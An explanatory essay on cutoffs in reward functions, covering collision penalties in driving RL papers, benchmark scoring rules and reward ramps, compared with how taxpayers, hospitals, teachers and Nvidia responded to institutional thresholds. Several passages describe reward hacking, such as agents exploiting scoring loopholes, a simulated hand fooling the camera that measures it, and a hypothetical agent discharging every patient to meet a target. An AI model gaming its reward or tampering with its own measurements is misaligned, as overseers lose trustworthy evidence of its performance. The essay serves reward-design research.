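The fraction is the number of safe trips for each crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip that ends in a crash. LeTS-Drive's routes are about 40 metres long, so under its reward, driving scores higher than staying parked if the car averages more than 1.02 kilometres between collisions. For the intersection, the threshold is 0.11 kilometres.

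They compared these figures with the crash rates of human drivers in the United States. As a very lenient standard, they took the crash rate of 16- and 17-year-olds and multiplied it by 37, a published estimate of the extra risk from drunk driving. All nine rewards were more lenient than that. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, allowed a crash rate 2,000 times that of a drunk teenager.

That comparison implies that the drunk teenager drives about 2,000 kilometres between crashes. LeTS-Drive's reward subtracts about 2,300 points for a collision at the car's average speed, but it would have to subtract about 4.4 million to require the car to drive that far between crashes.

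These figures are rough. The human rates include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulated car loses points for any contact. Knox and colleagues also had to guess several route lengths, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. One of the nine rewards comes from the rally game, where safe driving isn't expected. But these errors would have to add up to a factor of 2,000 to change the conclusion.

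A trained car can crash far less often than the indifference point suggests. In tests, LeTS-Drive hit something in 0.2% of drives, about one-nineteenth of the risk at that point. The car still gains by driving more safely whenever that takes little extra time. The reward sets the exchange rate between crash risk and delay. The car loses about 2,300 points for a crash at average speed and 1 point for each second of delay, so it should wait an extra second only if this cuts the risk of a crash by more than about 1 in 2,300.

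Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low, because an untrained car crashes constantly and may learn to stay still if each crash is heavily penalized. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty in stages to its proper value. They did not test either remedy.

### Eight checks for a reward

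The parking test and the indifference point are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for any reward function:

| Check | What to look for | Result in driving papers, or a hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A higher return for a drive that everyone agrees is worse | 7 of 9 rewards |
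| Accepted risk | An indifference point that people would find too dangerous | All 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | Rally cars that keep to the middle |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no effect on the reward | Hypothetical: a reward that ignores passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Hypothetical: penalties for both collisions and repair costs |
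| Trial-and-error design | Changes made to the reward because an agent learned badly | All 8 teams that described their methods |
| Incomplete description | No mention of the discount factor, time step or ending rules | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward has a fault. The other four are warnings.

The second check works well for cutoffs, though none of the checks is specifically about them. For each of the three cases above, it is enough to write down two short drives, such as a straight one and a weaving one, and compare their returns. The right pair can be hard to think of. Abouelazm and colleagues object that nobody can search for loopholes by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and they call for automatic tests.

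Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the published driving results. They suspect that researchers noticed them during development and adjusted the reward by trial and error until the loopholes went away. This tuning removes only the faults that appear in the situations the researchers tried, with the algorithm they used. A car trained for longer, or on other roads, may find new ones.

### Time to collision, comfort and newer scores

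A collision penalty gives no warning before the crash. Many rewards therefore add a term for time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their present course and speed. Abouelazm and colleagues give its general form:

reward = f(TTC) if TTC < t, and 0 otherwise

A situation counts as dangerous when the time to collision (TTC) is below the cutoff t. The penalty f can be constant or grow as the collision gets closer, for example in proportion to 1/TTC. Even a growing penalty jumps at the cutoff, from 0 to ½ if the penalty is 1/TTC and the cutoff is 2 seconds.

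Time to collision is also infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, however small the gap between them, because they would never meet. The car from the earlier sections, which follows 20 metres behind another at 25 m/s, would therefore pass any cutoff on time to collision, though its gap is only 0.8 seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision as a measure of urgent danger, because a short gap alone isn't always an emergency. A designer who also cares about following distance needs a separate term for the gap.

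Newer planners often train on, or compete for, scores made up largely of such rules. nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, gives full marks for time to collision if it never falls below 0.95 seconds. For full comfort marks, the car has to keep its braking below 4.05 m/s², its forward acceleration below 2.40 m/s² and its sideways acceleration below 4.89 m/s², and stay within limits on turning and on sudden changes in acceleration. Both marks are all or nothing for the whole drive, so braking at 4.0 m/s² throughout doesn't lower the comfort mark, and once a car has broken one comfort limit, braking harder doesn't lower it any further.

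nuPlan's rule on wrong-way driving leaves a gap too. A car keeps full marks if it travels less than 2 metres against the traffic in any one second, and gets half marks for up to 6 metres. A car that creeps along the wrong lane at 1.9 m/s therefore loses nothing under this rule.

NAVSIM, a related benchmark, combines its rules in a way that avoids some of the problems with collision penalties:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12

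A car that leaves the road scores zero however much progress it makes, because the first two terms multiply everything else. Inside the brackets, comfort is worth 2 points and full progress 5, so a planner scores higher by breaking a comfort limit whenever this raises its progress score by more than 0.4.

CaRL, a 2025 planner trained with reinforcement learning in both CARLA and nuPlan, also uses multiplication during training. Its reward is mainly for the share of the route it completes. Serious violations end the drive, and milder ones multiply the reward for progress by a factor below one. This removes much of the competition between terms, but the car keeps what it earned before the drive ended. A car that crashes halfway therefore still earns more than one that stays parked, unless the crash carries a further penalty larger than the reward already earned.

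## How people and firms respond to institutional cutoffs

Institutions also use cutoffs in tax brackets, hospital targets, exams and export limits. A student who scores 65 on an exam may pass while one who scores 64 fails. Economists have studied such cutoffs using the records of millions of people, which show where people ended up relative to the cutoff. Most of the driving papers don't report this for their cars.

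The usual sign of a response is bunching, an excess of people, firms or outcomes just on the favourable side of a cutoff.

### A small notch in numbers

Suppose a country taxes people who earn up to 100,000 at 16%, and people who earn more at 20% of their whole income. The total tax bill jumps at 100,000, so this cutoff is a notch. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 pays 16,000 and keeps 84,000. One more unit of income raises the tax by about 4,000. To keep 84,000 again, that person would have to earn 105,000.

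Nobody should choose an income between 100,000 and 105,000, because earning 100,000 leaves more money for less work. Economists call this the dominated range. If the tax rate rises from t to t + Δt at an income of z, then

width of the dominated range = Δt · z / (1 − t − Δt)

which here is 0.04 × 100,000 / 0.80 = 5,000.

People who earn more than 105,000 may also move down to the cutoff if they value the free time more than the lost money. The number who do depends on the elasticity of income, which is the percentage by which people raise their income when they get to keep 1% more of each extra unit they earn. Kleven and Waseem (2013) modeled this choice in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, a study of Pakistan's income tax. In their model, an elasticity of 0.1 is enough for people with incomes as high as 112,900 to move down to the cutoff.

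A kink has a much weaker effect than a notch. If the 20% rate applied only to the part of an income above 100,000, people with the same elasticity would reduce their incomes to the threshold from no higher than about 100,500. With an elasticity of zero, the kink would cause no bunching, while the notch would still empty the dominated range.

### Measuring the excess and the gap

Nobody can observe what people would have earned without the notch, so economists estimate it. They count people in narrow income bands, leave out the bands near the cutoff, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve then gives the number of people to expect in the missing bands. Suppose it predicts 100 people for every 1,000 of income:

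| Income | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,001 to 100,000 | 100 | 500 | +400 |
| 100,001 to 105,000 | 500 | 300 | −200 |
| 105,001 to 110,000 | 500 | 350 | −150 |
| 110,001 to 115,000 | 500 | 450 | −50 |

The 400 extra people below the cutoff must have come from above it. Kleven and Waseem therefore leave out more bands above the cutoff until the number of people missing from those bands equals the excess below it. In this example, that happens at 115,000.

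The dominated range still contains 300 of the expected 500 people, or 60%. No taste for money or leisure can explain why they are there. Economists put it down to frictions, a broad term for whatever keeps people from their best choice, such as fixed working hours or not knowing the tax rules. If frictions hold back the same 60% of people at every income near the cutoff, then without frictions the excess would be

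400 / (1 − 0.6) = 1,000 people

That is everyone who would have earned up to 10,000 more than the cutoff. In Kleven and Waseem's model, a response of this size implies an elasticity of only about 0.05.

Assuming a constant 60% is the weak point. People further above the cutoff gain less by moving, so frictions probably hold back more of them, in which case the true response is larger than 10,000. Its upper limit is 15,000, the point where the gap closes, because only the most responsive people would move from that far up.

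### Pakistan's income tax

Pakistan's tax schedule had many notches of this kind. *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (Waseem, 2013), a thesis that includes a version of the study, describes about 4 million tax returns from 2006 to 2009. The rate for self-employed people rose from 0 to 25% over 13 notches, and the rate for wage earners rose from 0 to 20% over 20 notches. At an income of 500,000 rupees, one more rupee raised the tax by 12,500 rupees for a self-employed person and by 5,000 for a wage earner.

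Round numbers complicate the measurement. Almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands, probably because they kept poor records. The notches also lie at round numbers, so some people would have reported exactly 500,000 even without a notch there. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analysed people who didn't round, and for the full sample they compared each notch with similar round numbers that had no notch.

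The table gives the results for people who didn't round, at four notches for the self-employed and six for wage earners. The first row compares the excess with the expected number of people in one 500-rupee band.

| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Excess below the notch | 1.7 to 5.5 times | 0.3 to 0.8 times |
| Share of the expected people still in the dominated range | 51% to 86% | About 90% |
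| Change in income without frictions | 5% to 15% | Mostly 2% to 5% |

The elasticities behind these changes were small, mostly between 0.05 and 0.15 for the self-employed on the cautious estimate, and about 0.05 or less for wage earners. People changed their incomes a lot in response to the notches even though they respond only weakly to tax rates. Some of the change is surely in what people reported rather than what they earned, since nobody else reports a self-employed person's income to the tax office.

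An earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* by Kleven and Waseem (2012), gives more direct evidence that the notches caused the bunching. Among the self-employed, a 2.5-percentage-point notch at 300,000 rupees produced more bunching than a 1-point notch at 200,000. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks, which effectively removed their notches. The bunching at the old cutoffs disappeared, and the new kinks produced little or no bunching.

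At another notch, anyone who earned at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it. Many people reported a share just under 50%, and some reported a share well below that. A smaller group reported exactly 50% and so faced the higher rates. They may have thought those rates applied only above 50%.

### Why people stay in the dominated range

On their tax returns, people declare their income and calculate the tax on it, so a mismatch suggests that they misunderstood the rates or the form. According to Waseem, about 15% to 30% of people in dominated ranges made such a mistake, compared with 5% to 10% of people just below the notches. Confusion is therefore part of the explanation, but most people in the dominated ranges calculated their tax correctly.

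Some of them probably couldn't adjust. A wage earner with fixed hours and a fixed salary can't easily earn 2% less, which fits the higher share of wage earners who stayed. Others may not have thought it worth the trouble, although self-employed people who crossed one of the larger notches lost 2.5% of their gross income.

People slowly learned to avoid dominated ranges. Almost nobody stayed in one for more than three years in a row, and the share of people in them fell over time, especially among those who filed every year. But new people kept entering them. The cutoffs also stayed fixed in rupees while prices rose by 8% to 20% a year, so someone whose income only kept up with prices could cross one without doing anything.

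### Bunching that is spread out

Kleven and Waseem divide people into those who don't respond and those who respond and can place their income exactly. This fits Pakistan, where the bunching is very sharp. In many other countries the bunching is spread over a range of incomes, which suggests that people respond but can't set their income precisely.

In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) model people who can choose only from a limited set of opportunities, such as particular jobs, contracts or numbers of shifts. These opportunities lie at random points along the income scale, and a single number, the average distance between them, describes how coarse the choice is.

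Take someone in the earlier example who would like to earn exactly 100,000 but can get only 92,000 or 103,000. The first leaves 77,280 after tax and the second 82,400. If the extra work isn't too unpleasant, the person sensibly takes 103,000, in the middle of the dominated range. In this model, the chance that a stretch of length L contains no opportunity is

e^(−L / average distance)

If opportunities are 5,000 apart on average, 37% of people have none in the 5,000 just below the cutoff. If the average gap is 1,000, fewer than 1% have none in that range.

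In Kleven and Waseem's model, this person would be unresponsive, while in Anagol and colleagues' model, the person is doing as well as possible. Both models probably apply to some people. A study that Anagol and colleagues cite attributes at least 30% of the frictions at a Norwegian tax notch to workers' poor knowledge of the tax system, a share that coarse choices can't explain.

Spread-out bunching also makes the elasticity harder to measure accurately. Some of it falls outside the bands the economist excluded when fitting the curve, which raises the curve and makes the excess look smaller than it is. In simulations, the usual method underestimated the elasticity by as much as half. Anagol and colleagues instead estimate the elasticity from the whole shape of the distribution. For small businesses in South Africa, they found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks, about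 twice what the usual method gave.

Businesses that paid a tax adviser bunched more tightly than those that didn't, as one would expect if advisers help them target a particular income. Many businesses treated the lowest kink, where they start to pay tax, as if it were a notch, so people can respond to a jump that isn't in the rules. They may have wanted to avoid the bother of making a payment at all, or wrongly believed that the new rate applied to their whole income.

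### Four hours in the emergency department

Taxpayers can often cross a cutoff by reporting a different number. Hospitals in England mostly crossed theirs by actually working faster, though they also took some shortcuts.

Since 2004, English emergency departments have had a target for the length of patients' stays. In the period that Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours of arrival. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week lost about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, roughly twice the average payment for a patient. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Many departments installed software that changed the colour of a patient's name after about three hours.

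Gruber and colleagues used records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving has a very large spike just before 240 minutes and then drops. Records from a large American hospital show no such spike.

To measure the effect of the cutoff, the researchers fitted a curve to waiting times below 180 minutes and above 400 minutes. Waits between those limits were on average 21 minutes shorter than the curve predicted. The average wait across all patients fell by 7 minutes. Patients who left before the cutoff instead of after it left 59 minutes earlier, which implies that hospitals moved about 12% of all patients across the cutoff (7 divided by 59).

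False records seem to explain little of the spike. People who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and the pattern of digits suggests that staff falsified fewer than 1% of the records. Also, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011/12. If falsifying times had been easy, those hospitals could have falsified a few more and avoided the penalty.

Hospitals did take other shortcuts. Admitting a patient to a ward ends the measured wait, and admissions rose sharply just before four hours. Some of this rise would have happened without the target, because patients with long waits tend to be sicker and more likely to need a bed. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated the admission rate to expect from the mix of patients who left before the cutoff. The actual rate was 4.6 percentage points (12%) higher.

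The extra admissions did not significantly increase procedures or days spent in hospital, so many of them seem to have been a way to meet the target. They still raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. Doctors also ordered about 5% more tests, probably to reach a decision sooner. When many patients were close to the four-hour mark, newly arrived patients who were likely to need a long stay waited longer.

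Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, among patients whom the target affected. After a year the reduction was about 3%. Gruber and colleagues estimated the cost at about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasted only a year and there were no later costs.

Their evidence also suggested that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, had saved these lives. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the more serious conditions had larger cuts in waiting time and larger falls in deaths, but no larger increase in admissions. On days when the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

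This result depends on assumptions, because England has no good records of waiting times from before the target. The most important assumption is that hospitals didn't pick healthier patients to speed up. The patients they moved had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the true fall in deaths larger than the estimate. The comparison also covers only the effect of the cutoff itself, with the same staff and equipment, so it leaves out any gains from the extra staff and software that the target brought in.

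Evidence from elsewhere is less clear. According to Open Forum, an Australian policy website, a study of 16 hospitals found that similar four-hour rules reduced crowding, but it did not establish whether they reduced deaths within 30 days.

### Second marking in New York

Teachers in New York's high schools got students across a cutoff by changing students' scores on the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. To graduate with a standard diploma, students needed at least 65 in each of five core subjects. Older cohorts could get a lesser diploma with 55. Until 2012, teachers marked the exams of students at their own school.

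In English, students were five times as likely to score 65, the pass mark, as to score 64, and in history they were 14 times as likely, according to a Stanford article by Andrews (2016). Students could hardly have caused this jump themselves, since only the markers had the charts that convert points into final scores.

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimate that between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff. The raised scores came from about 6% of all the exams students took.

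State guidelines made this easier by requiring schools to re-mark every mathematics and science exam that scored from 60 to 64. This rule creates an excess at 65 even if every teacher is honest. Suppose 100 students get each score, and re-marking is equally likely to raise a score by one point, lower it by one point or leave it alone. A third of the 64s then become 65s, but no 65 becomes a 64, because nobody re-marks the 65s. This leaves about 133 students at 65 and 67 at 64.

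Honest second marking would therefore make a 65 about twice as common as a 64 in this example. The real gaps in English and history were much larger, although the guidelines didn't require second marking in those subjects. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers raised the scores on purpose.

Two reforms ended the practice. In 2011, the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that had fallen just short, and manipulation dropped by about 80%. In 2012, teachers from other schools began marking the exams at central sites, and the remaining manipulation disappeared. Most of the manipulation had apparently depended on markers re-marking exams they knew were a few points short.

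Dee and colleagues think teachers manipulated exam scores mainly to spare students the consequences of failing. Schools and teachers also had incentives to raise pass rates, but the researchers found that these couldn't explain the manipulation. The amount of manipulation in a school depended partly on which teachers marked the exam.

The raised scores helped some students and harmed others. Students whose teachers raised their scores over a cutoff were 16.7 percentage points more likely to graduate, but 9.8 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues suggest that these students would have had to learn the introductory material properly if they had failed, and that passing left them unprepared for harder courses.

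### Chips designed around an export rule

A company can design a product's features to fit a rule. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it passed two cutoffs. One was a computing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. The other was a link speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

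Nvidia's A100, a chip for training AI systems, had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks of the new US export rules, Nvidia was offering a version in China called the A800, which it said met the rules (Reuters, 2022, *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls*). The A800's link speed was 400 GB/s, and *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* (HotHardware) reports that its other main features were the same or nearly so.

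The A800 still exceeded the computing cutoff. Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China* lists it at 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992. But because the rule joined its conditions with "and", lowering one feature was enough to avoid the restriction. Nvidia then did the same with its newer H100, cutting the link speed by about half to make the H800, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

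These changes had some effect. According to Fortune (2023), the government had included link speed because fast links make chips suitable for networking in data centres and supercomputers. A slower link makes a large cluster less efficient. But each chip could still compute as fast as before, and Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China, according to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry.

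In October 2023 the government removed the link-speed condition, so a computing score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. The change restricted the A800 and H800, along with several chips from Intel and AMD. The new rule also used a measure of computing power relative to the chip's size (Rhodium Group, *All In*, 2023). Without this second measure, a company could have split the computing among many small chips, each below the cutoff, and linked them together.

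Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how the design followed the rule:

| Chip | Computing score | Link speed | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Allowed | Allowed |

The 2023 rule's lower tier began at a score of 2,400 for chips of the H20's density, and the H20 scored just under that. Because the rule no longer covered link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the same fast links as the H100. The rule didn't cover memory speed either, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when running a large trained model.

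The revised 2023 rule still restricted Nvidia more than the 2022 rule, which the company had met by reducing only link speed. To meet the 2023 rule, it had to sell a chip with about 15% of the H100's computing score.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement covered chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, which made link speed a criterion again. The government later granted licences. In January 2026 it also began to consider licences for stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, with new cutoffs for computing power and memory speed.

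### People compared with artificial agents

Much of this behaviour has the same causes as that of artificial agents: a jump in the payoff, a downside to moving, and a limit on how precisely the person or agent can aim. Self-employed Pakistanis, who could choose the number they reported, bunched sharply at the notch. Hospitals had less control over their timing, so they started to hurry patients well before four hours, much as a noisy agent keeps a wider safety margin. They still missed the target sometimes, and admission rates stayed unusually high for about 20 minutes after the cutoff, probably because doctors had tried to meet it and just failed.

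Nvidia fits this account less well. It could set the A800's link speed exactly, and 599 GB/s would have met the rule, but it chose a lower speed than a purely optimising agent would have. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia was leaving room for a faster model the following year. Nvidia may also have expected the government to react, as it did. The cutoff in a fixed reward function doesn't change in response to an agent's behaviour, so the agent has no reason to hold back.

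People in a dominated range resemble an agent whose learning has stalled, but the causes differ. The agent hasn't found the cutoff, while a taxpayer could read the schedule but may not look, may misunderstand it, or may report the usual round number. A clearer tax form can help these taxpayers, but it wouldn't help an agent that learns only from its rewards. The weak response of Pakistani wage earners also doesn't show that agents will leave cutoffs alone, because an agent in a simulator can make millions of attempts and has no employment contract.

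Penalties for cheating matter too. Hospital staff could have met the target most easily by recording false times, but very few seem to have done so. Fear of getting caught and professional honesty may both explain this. The New York teachers had less to fear because colleagues at the same school did the marking. An agent that can influence its own measurements, like the simulated hand that hovered between the object and the camera, has no such restraint unless its designer adds a way to detect the trick and a penalty for it.

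People also care about things that a target leaves out. Gruber and colleagues argue that concern for patients limits how far doctors will go to meet the four-hour rule, since they will treat someone with a knife wound at once anyway. This concern makes it easier for the target to save lives even while hospitals game it, because doctors had their own reasons to prefer meeting it through faster treatment. An agent trained on the target alone would have no such preference, and could meet the target perfectly by sending every patient home on arrival, since a discharge within four hours counts as a success.

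## Ways to redesign and check a reward with cutoffs

New York ended exam manipulation by changing who marked the papers, and the US government rewrote its chip rule after Nvidia had designed around it. A reward designer can likewise change the rule or check more carefully what the rule rewards. Most remedies fix only one kind of cutoff exploit. For example, potential-based rewards and two-level cutoffs make repeated crossing less rewarding but don't stop an agent from settling just past a cutoff.

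### Smoothing the edge

If an agent stalls because the reward is flat, the designer can replace the jump with a ramp. DeepMind's control suite, a set of simulated robotics tasks, includes a function for this called tolerance, which Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, describe. It has four settings:

- The *bounds* are the limits of the acceptable range. Any value between them earns 1.
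- The *margin* is a distance outside the bounds. Without a margin, the reward drops straight to 0 at the bounds.
- The *value at margin* is the reward at exactly that distance.
- The *shape* determines how the reward falls. Three shapes reach zero at the margin, and four never quite reach it.

For the two-second gap, the bounds run from 2 to infinity. With a straight-line shape, a margin of 2 seconds and a value of 0 at the margin, tolerance equals half the gap until the gap reaches 2 seconds. Stretching this to the original scale of −1 to 1 gives, for a car at 25 m/s or more,

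reward = gap − 1 below 2 seconds, and 1 from there on

With the ramp, each extra second of gap earns one point. That slope is about 45 times the 0.022 that the jump gave the erratic car at a gap of 0.8 seconds, and it far outweighs the 0.03-point penalty for dawdling.

The margin has to be wide enough to reach the agent's starting point. A ramp that begins at 1.5 seconds doesn't help a precise car at 0.8 seconds. Shapes that never reach zero don't solve this. For example, a bell-shaped curve that gives a reward of 0.1 at the margin gives a reward of one billionth at three times the margin.

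But a wide ramp can change which behaviour earns more. Under the new reward, a fast car with a gap of 1.2 seconds earns 0.2 points a second, the same as a car that follows a slow lorry at a safe distance, and with any gap between 1.2 and 2 seconds the fast car earns more. Under the original reward, following too closely always earned less than keeping a proper gap. The designer can restore that order by raising the ramp only from −1 to 0.1 and keeping a jump at the cutoff. The slope is then 0.55 points per second of gap, which is still steep enough.

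Smoothing outside the bounds also leaves the inside flat, so gaps of 2 and 5 seconds still earn the same reward. It also brings the car closer to the edge, because falling slightly short now reduces the reward very little. By the formula for a kink, the car should fall short 3% of the time (0.03 divided by 1), so the erratic car aims for 2.75 seconds instead of 3.16, and the precise car for 2.09 instead of 2.18. If avoiding a collision takes three seconds, the full ramp helps the car learn but makes what it learns more dangerous.

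Averaging over time also softens a yes-or-no rule. In a tutorial task by Tassa and colleagues, a simulated creature has to press a button with a force between 5 and 10 units. The program checks the force 25 times per control step, and the reward is the share of checks that pass. A brief press therefore earns partial credit, but a steady force of 4.9 units still earns nothing.

### Tight and loose ramps in a fusion reactor

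A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Its controller has to keep the plasma in a chosen shape. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained controllers in simulation for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They converted each error into a reward using two settings, called good and bad:

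reward = 2 / (1 + 19^u), where u = (error − good) / (bad − good)

Any error at or below "good" earns the maximum reward of 1, and an error equal to "bad" earns 0.1. By default, "good" is 0.5 cm and "bad" is 5 cm. In a narrower version, they were 0 and 2.5 cm.

| Error | Default reward | Narrow reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
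| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |

According to Tracey and colleagues, a loose "bad" setting makes a reward signal easier to find but precise control harder to learn, because each improvement changes the reward less. A tight setting makes it hard to find any appreciable reward.

The first test used an easy task, in which the plasma starts in the right shape and the controller only has to hold it. Over five training runs, the average shape error was 0.57 cm with the default reward and 0.20 cm with the narrow one. The default result is close to 0.5 cm, below which the default reward stops increasing. However, the narrow reward both removed the flat part and steepened the ramp, so either change could explain the gain.

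A third version started with a loose ramp and narrowed it during training. It had no flat part either, but its error of 0.49 cm was not clearly better than the default's. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the agent's estimates of future reward lagged behind the changing reward, and that the agent was exploring less by the time the ramp became steep.

The harder task was to bring together two X-points, places where the magnetic field in the plasma's cross-section is zero.

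| Training | X-point error | Shape error | Plasma current error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 0.67 cm | 1.12 cm | 0.8% |
| Default, then more of the same | 0.54 cm | 0.72 cm | 0.5% |
| Default, then narrow X-point reward | 0.29 cm | 0.85 cm | 0.7% |
| Narrow X-point reward from the start | 1.20 cm | 4.54 cm | 6.1% |

Controllers trained with the narrow reward from the start typically failed to bring the second X-point to the right place. Training in two stages worked much better and cut the X-point error by 57% compared with the default. It may have slightly worsened the other two errors compared with training for longer, but those differences were not statistically significant.

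A designer can first use a loose ramp to get the agent near the goal, then a tight one to refine its behaviour. It is unclear why two separate stages worked on the hard task when gradually narrowing the ramp did little on the easy one.

Sharper rewards also can't remove every error. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for the DIII-D tokamak using the same formula, with "good" at 0 and "bad" at 8 cm. On the real machine, their best controller kept the average shape error below 1.2 cm in most cases, but the X-point was often about 4 cm off vertically. They attribute the remaining error mostly to differences between the simulator and the machine.

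### Rewarding the middle of a region

To move an agent away from an edge, the designer has to change the reward inside the region. Hagström, Garg and Oliveira (2024), in *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems*, do this for a simulated data centre with limits of 18 and 27 °C. Each of its two zones earns

comfort reward = e^(−0.2 · (T − 22.5)²) − 0.1 · (degrees outside the limits)

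The first part of the reward is a bell curve that peaks at the midpoint of the temperature range, to keep the agent as far as possible from the limits. The reward is 1 at 22.5 °C, 0.29 at 25 °C and 0.02 at the upper limit. The second part makes the reward keep falling beyond the limits, where the bell curve is almost flat.

The agent also loses 0.00001 points per watt. Suppose letting a zone warm by one degree saves 1,000 watts, or 0.01 points. When the zone is a small distance of x degrees from the target, one more degree loses about 0.4 · x points. The saving equals the loss at x = 0.025, so the agent should settle within 0.03 °C of the midpoint. In the data centre of Manjavacas and colleagues, which had the same limits but a linear penalty only outside them, the TD3 controller kept the temperature close to 27 °C.

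Staying safe in this way uses more energy. If 26 °C is just as safe for the equipment, the agent gives up nearly all the savings that the limits allow. Hagström and colleagues compare ways of training one controller across several data centres, not different reward shapes, so their results don't isolate the effect of the target.

A following distance has no upper limit, so its range has no midpoint. The designer can instead let the reward keep rising past the cutoff, say from 2 to 3 seconds. A slope of 0.05 points per second outweighs the penalty of 0.03 and moves the precise car from 2.18 seconds to about 2.99. With a slope of 0.3, the car aims for 3.06 seconds and falls short of three seconds a tenth of the time. But the designer now has to know that three seconds is the right target. If the true requirement is 3.5 seconds, the precise car still follows too closely.

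### Moving the cutoff

Institutions that expect gaming often raise the cutoff. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) work out how much to raise it. In their model, an institution publishes a rule, and people then change their measured features at some cost. In their example, a school admits children partly by how many books their parents own, because this number predicts success. Parents can fill an attic with unread books, which doesn't help the child.

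Suppose acceptance is worth D, each unit of change costs k, and the institution wants to accept only people who started at c or above. Someone who starts at x makes the change if

k · (published cutoff − x) < D

People will therefore travel a distance of up to D/k. If the institution publishes a cutoff of c + D/k, the people who gain by reaching it are exactly those who started above c.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which scores run from 1 to 100 and people are qualified if they start at 50 or above. Acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff, and each point they add to their score subtracts ⅓. Raising a score by 3 points therefore cancels the gain from acceptance, so the institution sets the cutoff at 52, 3 points above the highest unqualified score. People at 49 stay put, those at 50 and 51 move up to 52, and the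 institution classifies everyone correctly.

An institution that doesn't know c can learn the cutoff from examples whose features nobody has gamed. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries a range of published cutoffs, calculates who would end up above each one, and picks the cutoff with the fewest errors. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming.

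Hardt and colleagues also show that the rule should ignore any feature people can change for free, because its value gives no information about where they started. But their efficient algorithm needs costs with a simple structure. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that this structure seems unrealistic, because it makes moving between any two points free in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

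### Who pays for a higher bar

In the example with scores, qualified people at 50 and 51 incur costs of ⅔ and ⅓ just to prove they are qualified. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost for qualified people the social burden. They prove that this burden must rise if an institution becomes more accurate by raising its cutoff above the level that would be best without gaming.

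The burden can also be heavier for one group. Suppose the burden per point is ⅔ for that group instead of ⅓. A qualified member who scores 50 would have to bear a burden of 1⅓ for an acceptance worth 1, and so stays rejected.

Milli and colleagues illustrate the problem with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If gaining a point is equally hard for everyone, raising the cutoff widens the gap in burden between the two groups. This result is calculated from an assumed burden per point, not measured from what borrowers did. Milli and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff between the two extremes in many cases, or raising it gradually as people learn to game the rule.

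For an artificial agent, the D/k rule makes sense only when moving doesn't improve what the designer cares about, as with books in an attic. But a car that drops back is safer. With a jump of 2 points and a penalty of 0.03 points per second, D/k is 67 seconds, and the rule would require an impractically long following distance of 69 seconds.

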